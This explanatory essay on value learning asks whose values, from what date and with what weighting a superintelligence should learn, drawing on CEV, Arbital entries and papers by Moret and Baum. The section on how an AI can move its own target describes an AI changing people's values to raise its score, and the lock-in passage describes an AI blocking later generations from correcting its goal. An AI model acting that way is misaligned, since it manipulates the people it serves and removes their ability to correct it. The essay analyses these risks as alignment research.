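# Whose Values, and From When: Choosing the Reference Population and Date for an AI That Learns Human Values

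## Why learned human values need a named population and date

Value learning is a family of proposals in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Designers give an AI the goal of satisfying human values and let it learn from evidence what those values are, instead of writing the values in themselves. The proposals relevant here are for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work, whose actions could shape everyone's life for a very long time. Each proposal has to specify whose values the AI should learn, and as of what date.

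The reason to have an AI learn values is that people write poor specifications. Soares points out in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, which may be far from what anyone intended. He gives the example of a system told to cure cancer by finding a process that eliminates cancerous cells from a human body, which a process that kills the patient would satisfy.

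Daniel Dewey suggested value learning in 2011. *Value Learning*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, describes a machine that considers many possible sets of values and weights each by its likelihood. Suppose an AI doctor is 70% sure that a patient cares most about living longer and 30% sure that she cares most about being free of pain. Surgery would score 10 if she cares most about length of life and 2 if she cares most about pain, while a milder drug would score 7 and 8. Weighted by likelihood, surgery scores 7.6 and the drug 7.3, so the AI chooses surgery. If the patient then says something that makes the two possibilities equally likely, surgery scores 6 and the drug 7.5, so the AI chooses the drug. Its choice changes because it has better information about her, while its goal stays the same.

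The term "value learning" covers both modest and ambitious projects. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for learning explicit values from human demonstrations. One of its test cases is choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's. If there is only one driver, the population is that driver and the date is today. Choosing a population and date becomes hard with the larger aim that *What is ambitious value learning?* describes. That aim is to learn from human behaviour a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for better) that captures "what humans care about", so that an AI could improve the world more than people could by themselves.

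### From requests to extrapolated values

People sometimes ask for something that won't get them what they want. In an example from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred wants in the sense that he wants box B, and extrapolation means working out what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. More generally, extrapolated values are what people would want if they knew more, reasoned better and had reflected longer.

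The two Freds differ by a single fact, so the step from one to the other is short. Yudkowsky then considers a longer step, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and the question is what the code of a well-meaning AI should look like. Fred would need years of education and answers to moral questions that he cannot yet ask. Yudkowsky grants that Fred would probably write different AIs depending on how his life went. He calls the difficulty of explaining an extrapolated wish to the present person its "distance". Fred would agree with a short-distance wish as soon as he heard the explanation, but he would find a long-distance one incomprehensible. Extrapolation therefore always begins with a particular person in a particular state of mind, and the further it goes, the more the answer can depend on what happens along the way.

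Part of this difficulty comes from people's limited skill at pursuing their aims. Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard technique for inferring preferences from behaviour, assumes that a person's actions are close to the best way of getting what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and studies a person who is still learning what to do. It proves guarantees for some learning methods and shows that no guarantee is possible in other cases. But this person is getting better at pursuing one underlying aim, as Fred is when he finds out about box B, so the results don't cover someone whose aim itself changes.

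### Values change, and not always at their holder's choice

The phrase "human values" doesn't refer to a single set of values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), starts from the premise that values are "neither fixed nor universal". It cites the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who linked people's priorities to how secure their early years were: scarcity favours conformity and security, while stability leaves more room for autonomy and self-expression. If he is right, the results of a values survey depend partly on the respondents' childhoods. Values also change over time. Yudkowsky recalls that within living memory black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus. An AI that learned its values from the people who ran those buses would have learned that rule too.

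People's values change as they grow up, rather than unfolding from a fixed core, because the same early values can develop in different ways. A child who hates violence may become a pacifist, or may come to want a strong police force because it keeps violence down. Either view can grow naturally out of the child's, and experience decides which one does. Insisting that the adult's view was hidden in the child all along adds something unobservable and predicts nothing. More generally, values change because human minds are limited and the world keeps producing things that nobody has a view on yet. When embryo screening arrives, people have to form an attitude to it, and so they acquire a value they did not have. They also replace values, as when a meat-eater turns vegetarian on moral grounds, and refine them, as when someone whose honesty meant telling no lies decides that it also rules out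 misleading by silence.

Philosophers have described cases where people partly choose a change in their values. L. A. Paul writes about transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, that change a person's values in ways the person cannot foresee. Agnes Callard writes about aspiration, in which someone sets out to acquire a value, such as a love of difficult music, with only a dim idea of what is good about it.

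The best defense of the fixed-core view is that such changes are shallow. Fred lost interest in box A when he learned what was in it, but he loved diamonds throughout. Perhaps every change of values is like that, and something deeper, such as pleasure, stays constant. But one can posit a deeper value behind any change, and a theory that fits every possible change explains none of them. Even if people have always sought pleasure, that fact would give an AI little help in deciding what to do about slavery, burial or the schooling of girls.

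Some changes in values deserve more respect than others. Suppose a woman spends months going to concerts because she suspects she is missing something, and she comes to love the music. A man comes to love the same music after a sect isolates and drugs him. Both end up with the same value, so the difference must lie in the process. A plausible measure is how far each person directed the change and could have stopped or reversed it. By that measure, only the woman's change is legitimate. Someone whose video feed led them to love the same music falls somewhere in between, because nobody forced them but the company that built the feed wanted their attention.

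The distinction between manipulating people's values and letting them change freely is not yet fully defined. Antidepressants can chemically alter what a patient cares about, and few people object, but it is less clear what to think when the patient agreed to the drug and not to that effect. The distinction still matters for value learning because a designer can go wrong both by allowing manipulation and by blocking changes that people would have made freely. It also matters because the values recorded at any date already reflect both processes, since propaganda and advertising helped form them and so did honest argument.

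### The three choices in every proposal

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that there is no single aggregate view of society for an AI to find. Anyone who builds an AI to follow society's views must decide whose views to include (standing), how to measure them (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). He says designers cannot "let the AI figure it out", because any procedure for deciding who counts must start with some people whose views already count. He compares this to women's suffrage, where women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

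Measurement is a large problem in itself. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how steeply people discount the future, with rates running from −6% to infinity, and he puts much of the spread down to method. Standing and aggregation are choices of principle, and a third such choice, the date, has no separate place in his list. The three go by these names here:

- The reference population is the set of people (or other beings) whose values are the starting material. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls it the extrapolation base.
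- The reference date is the moment or period at which the AI takes their values.
- The weighting is how much each member counts in the combined result.

A designer who never thinks about whose values an AI should learn, or from what date, still makes both choices. Baum illustrates the choice of population with a self-driving car that learns how fast to go from its passengers. Fast driving suits them but burns more energy, and everyone else has to live with the pollution without having a say.

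Evidence suggests that the date matters even over two weeks. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in features such as number of dependants, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs, including six that appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that participants would not recognise them. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same pair changed about 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the considerations favoured different patients. Some participants seem to have simplified their decision rule over time, while others were inconsistent, perhaps from tiredness. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI should follow the earlier answer, the later one, both or neither. Two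 weeks of kidney questions cannot show how far values move in a century, and some of the change was surely noise. But the study shows that even one person's answers need a date, and that researchers cannot tell from the answers alone whether the person changed their mind or was just inconsistent.

*Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) observes that people often compromise their values for a while and return to them later. This is a reason to learn values from a period rather than a single moment, which may be too short.

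The question of date also came up indirectly in the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*. A reader objected that someone with different life experiences would be a different person with different values, so observing a person in simulated lives could never yield one consistent utility function. The post's author suggested starting from the person as they are now, counting all their memories up to the present as part of them. This answers the objection by fixing a date, though the author conceded that some people would find the starting point arbitrary.

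Even when the population and date are fixed, the way people's values are weighted can reverse the result. Yudkowsky would let a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%, whereas the 60% would win a simple majority vote. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, note that alignment methods tend to combine people's values "often implicitly or indirectly". For example, a system that learns from published writing gives more weight to people who publish more, whether or not anyone intended it.

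### How an AI can move its own target

Leaving the date open makes the goal vague and, more seriously, lets an AI meet it by changing people's values. An AI with the goal "satisfy human values, whatever they are" has good reason to study those values closely. If it studies them well, it will find that upbringing, schooling, law, the media and its own actions all help to form them. It can then close the gap between the world and what people want by changing either one.

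According to a familiar argument, a capable agent will leave its goal alone. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill, because becoming a murderer would be terrible by his present standards. Similarly, an AI that judges a change of goal by its current goal will normally reject the change.

The argument gives no protection here, because what the goal refers to can change while its wording stays the same. Similarly, a bank that lends at a published benchmark rate and also helps set that benchmark can change what every borrower owes without amending any contracts.

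In the earlier example of the patient, the odds are even and the drug leads with a score of 7.5. The AI doctor could also talk her out of minding pain and then operate. If its goal refers to the values she will hold afterwards, this option scores 10 and is the best available. If its goal refers to the values she holds now, the operation still scores 6, so talking to her gains nothing. The two scores differ only because they use her values from different dates. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) made the point early that an agent designed to track human values as humanity changes has an incentive to modify humans to obtain higher scores.

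People's dislike of manipulation would hold the AI back if their present views determine its score, but if their later views do, the AI could change that dislike too. Understanding people better doesn't solve the problem either. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) finds no neat resolution even for an AI that knows exactly how preferences change.

Tomašev and colleagues collect experiments in which AI changed people's opinions. Writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. GPT-4, given basic demographic information, was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. Short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Changing opinions falls short of changing values, but the studies date from 2023 to 2025 and probably understate what newer systems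 can do. Religions and states have reshaped what people want with much cruder means. Genetic engineering and brain implants, if they mature, would allow changes that persuasion cannot achieve.

An AI with no such incentive would still change the values it is meant to learn, because people would grow up with it. Chess programs changed how people regard chess, though none was designed to. People can also change these values on purpose. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) describes how someone might shift society's aggregate values to bias the AI systems that follow them.

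### Six candidate references

Most answers to the questions of who and when fall under one of six references.

- The AI could learn from everyone alive on the day it starts running, as in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), his proposal that an AI act on what humanity's extrapolated wishes agree on.
- It could take humanity in the last years before superintelligence and keep that snapshot, a reference fixed at one date and not updated afterwards.
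- It could work from a no-AI baseline, the values that people would have held had the AI not influenced them.
- It could count everyone who has ever lived.
- It could set culture aside and take evolved human nature, the dispositions that natural selection gave the species.
- It could follow a reference that moves, and revise its account of human values as people change.

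## Everyone alive when the AI is switched on

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that CEV's programmers start with "humanity's billions as they exist today" and let the majority's extrapolated wishes decide later whether to make chimpanzees citizens. Programmers get no larger vote than anyone else, and neither do wise or kind people, because someone would first have to decide who those people are. He argued that if the best people alive aren't good enough as they are, their values need extrapolating too, and then one may as well extrapolate everyone's. The extrapolated wishes may rewrite this procedure, so it determines only whose values count at the start.

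Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives a much fuller defence. It keeps existing humans as the population and gives reasons, group by group, for leaving everyone else out. It also moves the date later, because CEV had by then become a possible target for a project's second AI, to be launched after a simpler and more limited one had dealt with the immediate danger. The people alive at that launch would already have lived for some time with a very capable machine.

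### What the ancient Greeks could have built

The guess on Arbital is that if the ancient Greeks had invented superintelligence, they would have asked it for glorious deaths in battle, and a machine powerful enough to hold them to that would have spoiled the future for everyone born since. The simple lesson is that nobody should write the values of their own time into such a machine, including modern ones. Someone who wants an AI to pursue liberal democratic values would probably want to revise the definition after more discussion, and shouldn't want to live with the first draft for a million years.

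It is harder to work out what careful Greeks should have done instead, if they had noticed that people change their minds and that they themselves might be wrong. They couldn't simply tell the machine to do what is right, because a program needs a question it can compute, and the word "right" doesn't specify one. Letting values change at random would be no better, since most changes aren't improvements. They could have asked the machine to predict what people would believe in a thousand years and act on that, but the machine would influence those beliefs. If it did nothing, people might by then have ruined their own minds in a botched attempt to make themselves happy.

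The remaining task is to define which kinds of change count as progress without specifying where they lead. Arbital's entry lists three: changes that come from learning facts, considering more arguments, and understanding oneself better. In one of its examples, a person wants to outlaw green shoes and believes the motive is public spirit. They would drop the idea if they were shown how bitter they feel towards people who wear green shoes. This result doesn't require building a view about shoes into the procedure.

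People can also agree on a method more easily than on its results. The entry gives the example of two scientists, one convinced that an electron weighs 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and the other that it weighs 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴. Neither wants an AI to be given the other's number, or a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹, but both could accept an AI that works out the answer from evidence by rules they share. Similarly, people who disagree about war or animals might all accept extrapolation, at least until they see its results.

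The careful Greeks would still have needed to decide whose values to extrapolate, and the three kinds of progress don't help with that.

### Why stop at the living

For each group that CEV leaves out, Arbital draws on some mixture of three arguments.

One reason to start with this group is that its members can add others later. If almost everyone, after thinking about it long enough, would want mammals to have a say, their extrapolated values will give mammals a say. If they wouldn't, programmers who had included mammals from the start would have built in a mistake that might be hard to remove. The same goes for any intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe, and for the dead. The entry's example is Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction and died in 1964. A supermajority of extrapolated people could still decide it would be fair to count him.

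Another argument is that outsiders might bring in strange preferences. Nobody knows what an animal would want if it knew more and reasoned better. In the entry's example, animals outvote humans and choose a world in which they rule like gods over other, suffering animals. Intelligent beings elsewhere might have wishes as alien as those of an ichneumon wasp, whose larvae eat caterpillars alive. As the entry acknowledges, this argument barely applies to the dead, since their values would differ less from those of the living than any other excluded group's.

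The last argument is that living people, unlike animals, aliens and the dead, can support an AI project, obstruct it, or resent being shut out of it. "Everyone alive" is also a simple boundary, which the entry calls a Schelling point, an option people settle on without consulting each other because it stands out. Programmers who want to avoid a fight over control of the AI should therefore give every living person, and no one else, an equal share. A person who cares about animals can use as much of that share as they like to protect them. They may think it unjust that they have to use any of it this way, but their neighbour may not care about animals at all, and the programmers have no special reason to side with either of them.

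The entry concedes that its first two arguments against including mammals would also justify extrapolating nobody but the builders. The builders could say that if including the rest of humanity is right, their own extrapolated values will lead to it, and that the rest of humanity might turn out to want something horrible. Only the argument from agreement gives a reason to include everyone else, because billions of people could object to being left out.

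It has trouble with people who are alive and can't object. Young children have no vote, and tribes that have never met the outside world don't know that anyone is building an AI. The entry also wants to count cryonics patients, people frozen after legal death in the hope of revival, provided that someone could in fact revive them. It gives four reasons for including all of these:

- ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring powerless dead ones;
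- they will be present in the future that the AI shapes;
- their relatives might take offence if the AI left them out;
- counting them keeps the boundary simple.

None of these reasons picks out exactly the people it is meant to cover. Many animals now alive will be present in the future, and so will a child born the day after launch. A widow might take offence on behalf of a husband who died last week. Counting frozen people who are legally dead complicates the boundary, since it then depends on what medicine will one day be able to do. The reason about powerless people is the best of the four, but it is a judgment about fairness, not about who can cause trouble.

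Arbital describes the living as a circle that takes in "everyone in the current political process". In classical Athens, the political process included adult male citizens but excluded women, slaves and resident foreigners. An Athenian who built a superintelligence and gave a share to everyone whose political support he needed would have handed the future to a minority of his city. Those men might have included the others after enough reflection, but the women of Athens would have had no guarantee of it.

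The defence of "everyone alive" mixes the aim of treating people fairly with the aim of preventing a fight. Fairness requires including the powerless, but excluding animals or the dead then requires a further argument. Preventing a fight gives no reason to include the powerless, and it leaves unclear why the powerful should settle for equal shares.

### Whether equal shares for the living are an obvious choice

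Yudkowsky's 2004 argument for including the whole world is meant to serve both aims. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are about to build a superintelligence, know they aren't wise, and fear ruining the future of Islam. To find safeguards against their own errors, they ask what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew in the same position. He wouldn't study the Qur'an if they told him to, and he would never agree to include only Muslims, though they would like him to. They would do better to tell him to distrust his present self, to extrapolate, and to include everyone. Then they notice that he would give them the same advice. Yudkowsky concludes that anyone who offers an opinion on the design should recommend a general policy, because he will delete their own name from whatever they recommend.

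The rule deals with Dennis, a character in the paper who thinks it would be fair for him to own the world. It does less well against people who recommend a general policy that happens to suit them. A reader's comment under the Arbital entry presents five:

- Alice wants equal weight for each living person.
- Bob wants equal weight for every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate.
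- Carol, who is rich, wants weight in proportion to people's present influence.
- Another Dennis, an old-fashioned one, wants equal weight for all humans who have ever lived.
- Evelyn, who has many children, wants to give weight to the people who would have existed in future generations.

None of them names anybody. The commenter thinks none of the five is a strong enough Schelling point to stop people from arguing for one of the others.

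Equal shares also might not keep the peace, according to the comment. The natural way to avoid conflict is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to break away. Under equal shares, almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved in AI would lose most of their influence, and these are the people best placed to wreck the plan. An investor who now has a thousand times the influence of an average person would lose 99.9% of it. Wanting to be fair doesn't determine a single answer either. Someone who became dictator of the world tomorrow and wanted to behave decently could share out all resources equally or leave them where they are, and people would justifiably object to both.

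The commenter accepts that a superintelligence might create so much wealth that people who want happy, ordinary lives would not care about their shares. But many people also care about the rest of the world, such as whether wild nature survives or their religion spreads. Those wishes compete for the same land, matter and energy however rich everyone becomes. Someone replied by pointing to the sections on selfish majorities and on whom to include, which were added after the comment, but doubted that they would satisfy the commenter.

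Political practice gives Alice some support that the comment leaves out. Most countries give each adult citizen one vote, and this is probably the most widely recognised principle of equal standing. But Carol's rule is familiar too. Shareholders vote by the number of shares they own, and the International Monetary Fund gives more votes to larger economies. Since companies build the most capable AI systems, the people involved in choosing a weighting may find Carol's rule more natural. Equal shares for the living is probably the most widely acceptable of the five rules, but not everyone would expect everyone else to pick it.

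### A selfish majority and the contributor check

Under equal shares, the outcome depends heavily on what most people turn out to be like. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that only 20% of humanity is nice or would become so when extrapolated. Ordinary selfishness would keep the other 80% from voting for their own misery. But they might vote to let people do anything they like with their own computers, including creating conscious beings and torturing them, since the voters would lose nothing by it. They might also vote to strip the 20% of any say.

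He called this a real possibility but declined to design the procedure to rule it out. In his view, programmers who adjust the procedure until it gives the answer they think is right have indirectly taken over the world. He does allow programmers to refuse to go ahead and to appoint a "Last Judge", a tolerant, broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and returns a single yes or no.

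Looking at the outcome is also risky. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there. Ancient Greeks who looked at their extrapolated values would have seen no glorious deaths in battle and been tempted to overrule the result. But if they had refused on principle to look, a mistake in the program could have turned their world into paperclips.

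Arbital describes a step-by-step procedure for the AI that gives its builders a veto without showing them the result. It starts from a case in which 90% of people, however well their values are extrapolated, would keep rights for themselves and allow artificial people to be created and mistreated.

1. It works out what everyone alive would want, as if nobody were going to check the answer.
2. It extrapolates only the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed, and gets from them a yes or no on the first result. They can't amend it.
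3. If the answer is yes, the AI acts on the first result.
4. If the answer is no, it extrapolates everyone again, but discards any part of a person's decision-making that, given unchecked power, would ignore other people's wishes and welfare.
5. The extrapolated contributors vote on this fallback. If they accept it, the AI acts on it, and if they don't, it shuts down safely and the builders think again.

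The AI also has to remove two kinds of strategic thinking. In the first step, some extrapolated people might trim their wishes to get past the check, so the AI deletes their concern about being checked. In the second, the contributors might reject a tolerable result because they expect to like the fallback better, so the AI deletes that expectation from their reasoning. They should refuse only a result too horrible to allow. The entry's defence of the fallback is that nobody can complain about it without contradicting themselves, because the people who lose part of their say were willing to act against others without asking, and the builders have done no more than that to them.

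The contributors end up choosing among three outcomes, which takes about 1.6 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 3). Yudkowsky allowed programmers the same amount in 2004, when he suggested that they might try three versions of the procedure before giving up. Even one bit is enough to decide whether eight billion people get the future they would have wanted, and the builders make that decision, although the original rule gave them no larger vote than anyone else.

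The fallback also depends on what "others" means. In the case the check is designed for, the selfish majority may be quite considerate towards other humans and cruel only to artificial people. If "others" means existing humans, much of that majority passes the filter, the fallback result is much like the first, and the AI shuts down. If "others" includes artificial people, the builders have already decided that artificial people count, which is a question the procedure was meant to settle by extrapolating people's values.

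A small minority can do as much damage as a selfish majority if the weighting rule is wrong. Arbital's entry borrows Bostrom's idea of a parliament in which each view can use its influence on the questions it cares about most. In such a parliament, a few people who strongly oppose cruelty to animals could prevent it, since most others would gain little from it. But negotiators need to know what happens if they fail to agree, and in Bostrom's original version each party then has some chance of becoming dictator. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to the entry crediting Thomas Cederborg with spotting the consequence of this rule.

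Suppose a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if people can't agree on a deal, and 1% of people truly want to create hell for everyone else. If the best future scores 1, nothing at all scores 0 and hell scores −100, then without a deal everyone else faces a 99% chance of 1 and a 1% chance of −100, which averages −0.01. That is slightly worse than nothing, so they would be better off giving the 1% every resource in return for a promise not to create hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out a random dictator as the starting point for negotiation. He wrote that anyone who can't reliably see the problem, perhaps including himself, isn't reliable enough to implement CEV.

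### Animals and digital minds

Factory-farmed animals already live much as the artificial people in Arbital's example would. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret proposes widening CEV's reference population to all present and future sentient beings, meaning those that can have good or bad experiences.

Moret begins with two proposals that nobody would accept. One extrapolates only the values of the chief executive of the company that builds the AI, and the other extrapolates only men's values. Either might turn out well. Men who knew more and had reflected longer might want women's interests to count exactly as much as their own. People would still reject the second proposal, because women would get only the consideration that men's extrapolated values happened to give them, which might be too little. Moret argues that animals are in the same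 position under CEV. This is an effective answer to the claim that extrapolated humans can choose to give animals standing. They can, but nobody thinks the same possibility is good enough for women.

Moret also thinks animals are at greater risk. People tend to care less about beings unlike them, and they already inflict enormous suffering on farm animals for the pleasure of eating them. Digital minds could fare even worse. Citing work by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, he notes that copying a digital mind may take far fewer resources than raising a human child. A suffering digital population might need little upkeep, and its suffering could be hard to detect. A superintelligence that served only human values might therefore allow suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. Moret considers even a small chance of this a very strong reason to include the possible victims from the start.

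The record of animal farming supports Moret's view, but less strongly than he suggests. It shows what people do with their present knowledge and habits, both of which extrapolation is supposed to change. Many people who eat meat avoid learning how farms treat animals, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would want if they knew. It does show that extrapolation would have to change people a great deal, and a designer who doubts that it would do so has reason to agree with Moret.

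The two positions also differ over which mistake is worse. On Arbital, the danger is that programmers include beings who don't matter and can't remove them later. Moret replies that uncertainty about whether a being is sentient doesn't justify excluding it. A real chance that it is sentient means a real chance of harming it, which is enough reason to include it. He would therefore admit almost all animals, including many invertebrates.

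The difficulty is how much each of them would count. Insects vastly outnumber people, so if every individual had an equal share, humans would have almost no influence. Moret himself relies on numbers to answer the worry that predators might bring violent wishes into the population. He replies that their victims would be far more numerous and would want above all not to suffer. That may be right about suffering, but it leaves everything else that humans care about, such as music or justice, to a population made up mostly of insects. Giving simpler minds less weight would avoid this, but someone would have to decide how much weight each kind of mind gets.

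It is also unclear what it would mean to extrapolate a squirrel's values. Moret admits that nobody has any idea what a squirrel would want with more knowledge and better reasoning, but points out that people don't know their own extrapolated values either. Yudkowsky had found a similar problem with human infants. He observed that nothing in a six-month-old's mind aims at becoming an adult, and that this goal comes from the child's genes and parents. An AI that extrapolated the infant's wishes alone might produce a vastly more capable infant rather than an adult. His solution is to use the extrapolated values of humanity as a whole to determine how infants should develop. Squirrels have no usual path to reflective adulthood, so whoever designs the extrapolation would supply much of the value content it was supposed to discover.

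Moret ends with reservations. An AI built to value digital minds might create enormous numbers of them and, through some error, fail to detect their suffering. A single sign error could make it pursue the opposite of what all sentient beings want. If those who control the decision prefer ordinary CEV, pressing for the wider version might provoke a reaction that leaves animals worse off. He concludes that designers have very strong reasons to prefer the wider population if they could implement it successfully, but that it is unclear whether they should try.

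### The boundary problem and the census date

Moret appeals to a principle from democratic theory to answer the objection that most voters would reject his proposal. The principle is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Political theorists offer it as a solution to the boundary problem, which is that a vote can't settle who belongs to the group that votes, as in Baum's example of women's suffrage.

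For an ordinary decision, such as where to build a dam, the principle gives a rough answer. For a superintelligence, it includes every human and animal alive and everyone who will ever exist. The principle is also circular, because whom the AI affects depends on what it does, and what it does depends on who has a say. If the reference population wants to settle other planets, trillions of people who would otherwise never exist will have interests in how that goes. So nobody can list the affected beings until somebody has decided what the AI should do.

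"Everyone alive at launch" resolves the circularity by convention, but who falls just inside or outside the group is arbitrary. Delaying the launch by a day would add more than 300,000 people and remove more than 150,000. Delaying it by a year would add well over 100 million and remove more than 50 million. A government that cared enough about the outcome could also change the population on purpose by raising its birth rate, prolonging the lives of people whose values it liked, or starting a war. These methods are slow or monstrous, and most of them would shift the total only a little.

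Digital minds would make it quick and cheap to give some values more weight by adding people to the population. Suppose a company can run a working copy of one person's mind and the AI counts each copy as a person. If the number of copies doubles every day, it passes eight billion after 33 days, and that person's values then have more than half the weight.

Moret guards against an AI that does this for its own purposes. Suppose the AI tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, and eight billion people had on average 60% of what they wanted. It could create 792 billion simple minds that want only to hear a pleasant tone, and play it for them. Average satisfaction would rise from 60% to 99.6% without benefiting any human. Under Moret's rule, the AI tries at each moment to satisfy only the beings who exist at that moment. They wouldn't want simple minds to outweigh them, so it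 doesn't create any. If new minds appear for other reasons, the AI counts them from then on.

The rule does nothing about copies that people make before launch. After launch, it protects the existing population as a whole, but not a minority within it. A majority could approve creating more minds like its own, and each increase would make the next easier to approve.

Designers could make all copies of a person share that person's single weight. This works for recent copies, but after ten years of separate life, two copies may disagree about nearly everything, and nobody would ask them to share a vote if both had begun as ordinary people. Setting a census date and counting only those who existed on that date is simpler. If the date falls before anyone can copy a mind, nobody gains weight by copying. But the AI would count some people who had died before it started and leave out every child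 born since the census.

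## Humanity in the last years before superintelligence

The AI could use humanity's values from shortly before anyone built a superintelligence, perhaps in the late 2020s, as its permanent reference. Most of these people would also belong to the population CEV uses, which is everyone alive at launch. But by launch they would have spent some time with very capable machines, and an earlier date is meant to capture their values before those machines change them.

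### What a fixed date protects

The people in the snapshot existed, so their values are a matter of historical fact, however hard they are to establish, whereas a no-AI baseline depends on how people would have lived in a world that never existed. The people in the snapshot also left far more evidence of their views than any earlier generation, in surveys, videos and online posts.

More importantly, a later AI can't change what people valued in those years. The AI doctor had nothing to gain from changing its patient's mind when its goal referred to values she already held. Fixing the date likewise removes the AI's incentive to change anyone's values. But someone could still mislead the AI by forging or deleting records of what people valued.

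A snapshot also guards against slow change that nobody would have chosen as a whole. Suppose each generation replaces a random 2% of its values and considers every replacement an improvement. After 200 generations, less than 2% of the original values remain, though no generation thought its own changes were drastic. Inherited dispositions used to limit how far a culture could drift, because every child started out with much the same appetites and attachments. Genetic engineering and brain implants could remove that limit, and 200 rounds of change might then take decades. An AI that followed each generation's current values would help with every round. A snapshot would let it compare each change with the original values instead.

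### What people in the late 2020s have not thought about

The snapshot would contain no considered view on much of what the AI will have to decide. Suppose someone invents a way to copy a person's mind onto a computer. Is the copy married to the original's wife? Does it owe half his debts? If pollsters asked people this today, they would get first reactions. Even in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, some people's answers wavered, and choosing between two patients is much easier to picture than being married to a copy. More such questions will arise over time, since each new technology raises questions that only make sense to people who know the previous one.

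Even familiar values may stop suiting people's circumstances. Many people admire hard work and think less of able adults who live off others, which makes sense as long as somebody has to grow the food. If machines did all the necessary work, an AI that followed values recorded in 2028 might keep inventing jobs because people admired workers then.

The snapshot would also preserve the period's racism and sexism, moral rules from religions that took shape long before modern science, and the opinions of many people who never had the chance to get a good education. People in the 2020s condemn much of what their great-grandparents believed, and they have no reason to think they are the first generation without such errors.

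If the snapshot is the AI's final goal, those errors may be permanent. Suppose people in 2150 decide that the values of 2028 were wrong about something and want to change the goal. The AI judges the change by the values of 2028, finds it harmful and opposes it. Since the AI is far more capable than they are, it prevents the change, perhaps by steering public debate so early that nobody ever proposes it. This is value lock-in, in which one period's values become permanent because powerful systems enforce them. It can happen even if the AI isn't hostile to the people of 2150 and only does what its designers asked.

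Whoever builds the first superintelligence has to give it some goal, and so will impose something on later generations. A defender of the snapshot can point this out, but it doesn't oblige the builders to choose their own generation as the reference.

### Correcting errors without moving the date

A designer can take a snapshot of the people of 2028 and have the AI extrapolate their values from there. This is much better than freezing their stated opinions, because their prejudices would survive only if they withstood better information and longer thought. For example, a man who wants to keep foreigners out because he wrongly believes that they commit most crimes would change his mind on learning the figures.

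Some prejudices don't rest on a mistaken belief, though. Another man may know all the research on women's abilities and still want his daughters to obey their husbands. Reflection might change his mind or only make him better at defending his view.

New technology causes a different problem. To find out what the people of 2028 would think about copied minds, the AI would have to give its simulated people both the facts and something like the experience of living among copies, perhaps including a friendship with one. The AI would have helped to make the world that this experience came from, and it would choose which parts of that world they saw and in what order. So extrapolation brings back some of the influence that the early date was meant to exclude. The designer could restrict what the simulated people see, but every restriction leaves them less able to judge.

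The people of 2028 might also prefer, on reflection, not to be the reference population. Many parents hope their children will be wiser than they were. If most people's extrapolated values included a similar hope for later generations, an AI following those values would use later generations as its reference instead of the 2028 snapshot. Yudkowsky's CEV permits this because the extrapolated wishes may rewrite the procedure. A designer who permits the change may lose the snapshot's protection against drift, but forbidding it would override the values the snapshot was meant to respect.

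### Fixing ends and leaving means free

Some people would welcome immediate lock-in if it covered only terminal values, the things people want for their own sake. Instrumental values, the things people want because they lead to something else, could still change. For example, a man may want all human beings to flourish but believe that members of another race are not fully human. If he meets some of them and sees that he was wrong, he begins to care how they fare. He has corrected a belief without changing what he wants for its own sake.

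According to this argument, changes like his are good and an AI should leave room for them, but changes in terminal values are almost always bad. No fact can show people that they should want different things as ends in themselves, so such changes come from accident, fashion or pressure, and they are losses by the person's own standards. A well-aligned superintelligence would see this and lock in people's terminal values as soon as it started, without doing them a disservice. A value is instrumental if the person, when asked why they want something, names a further goal, and terminal if they just want it.

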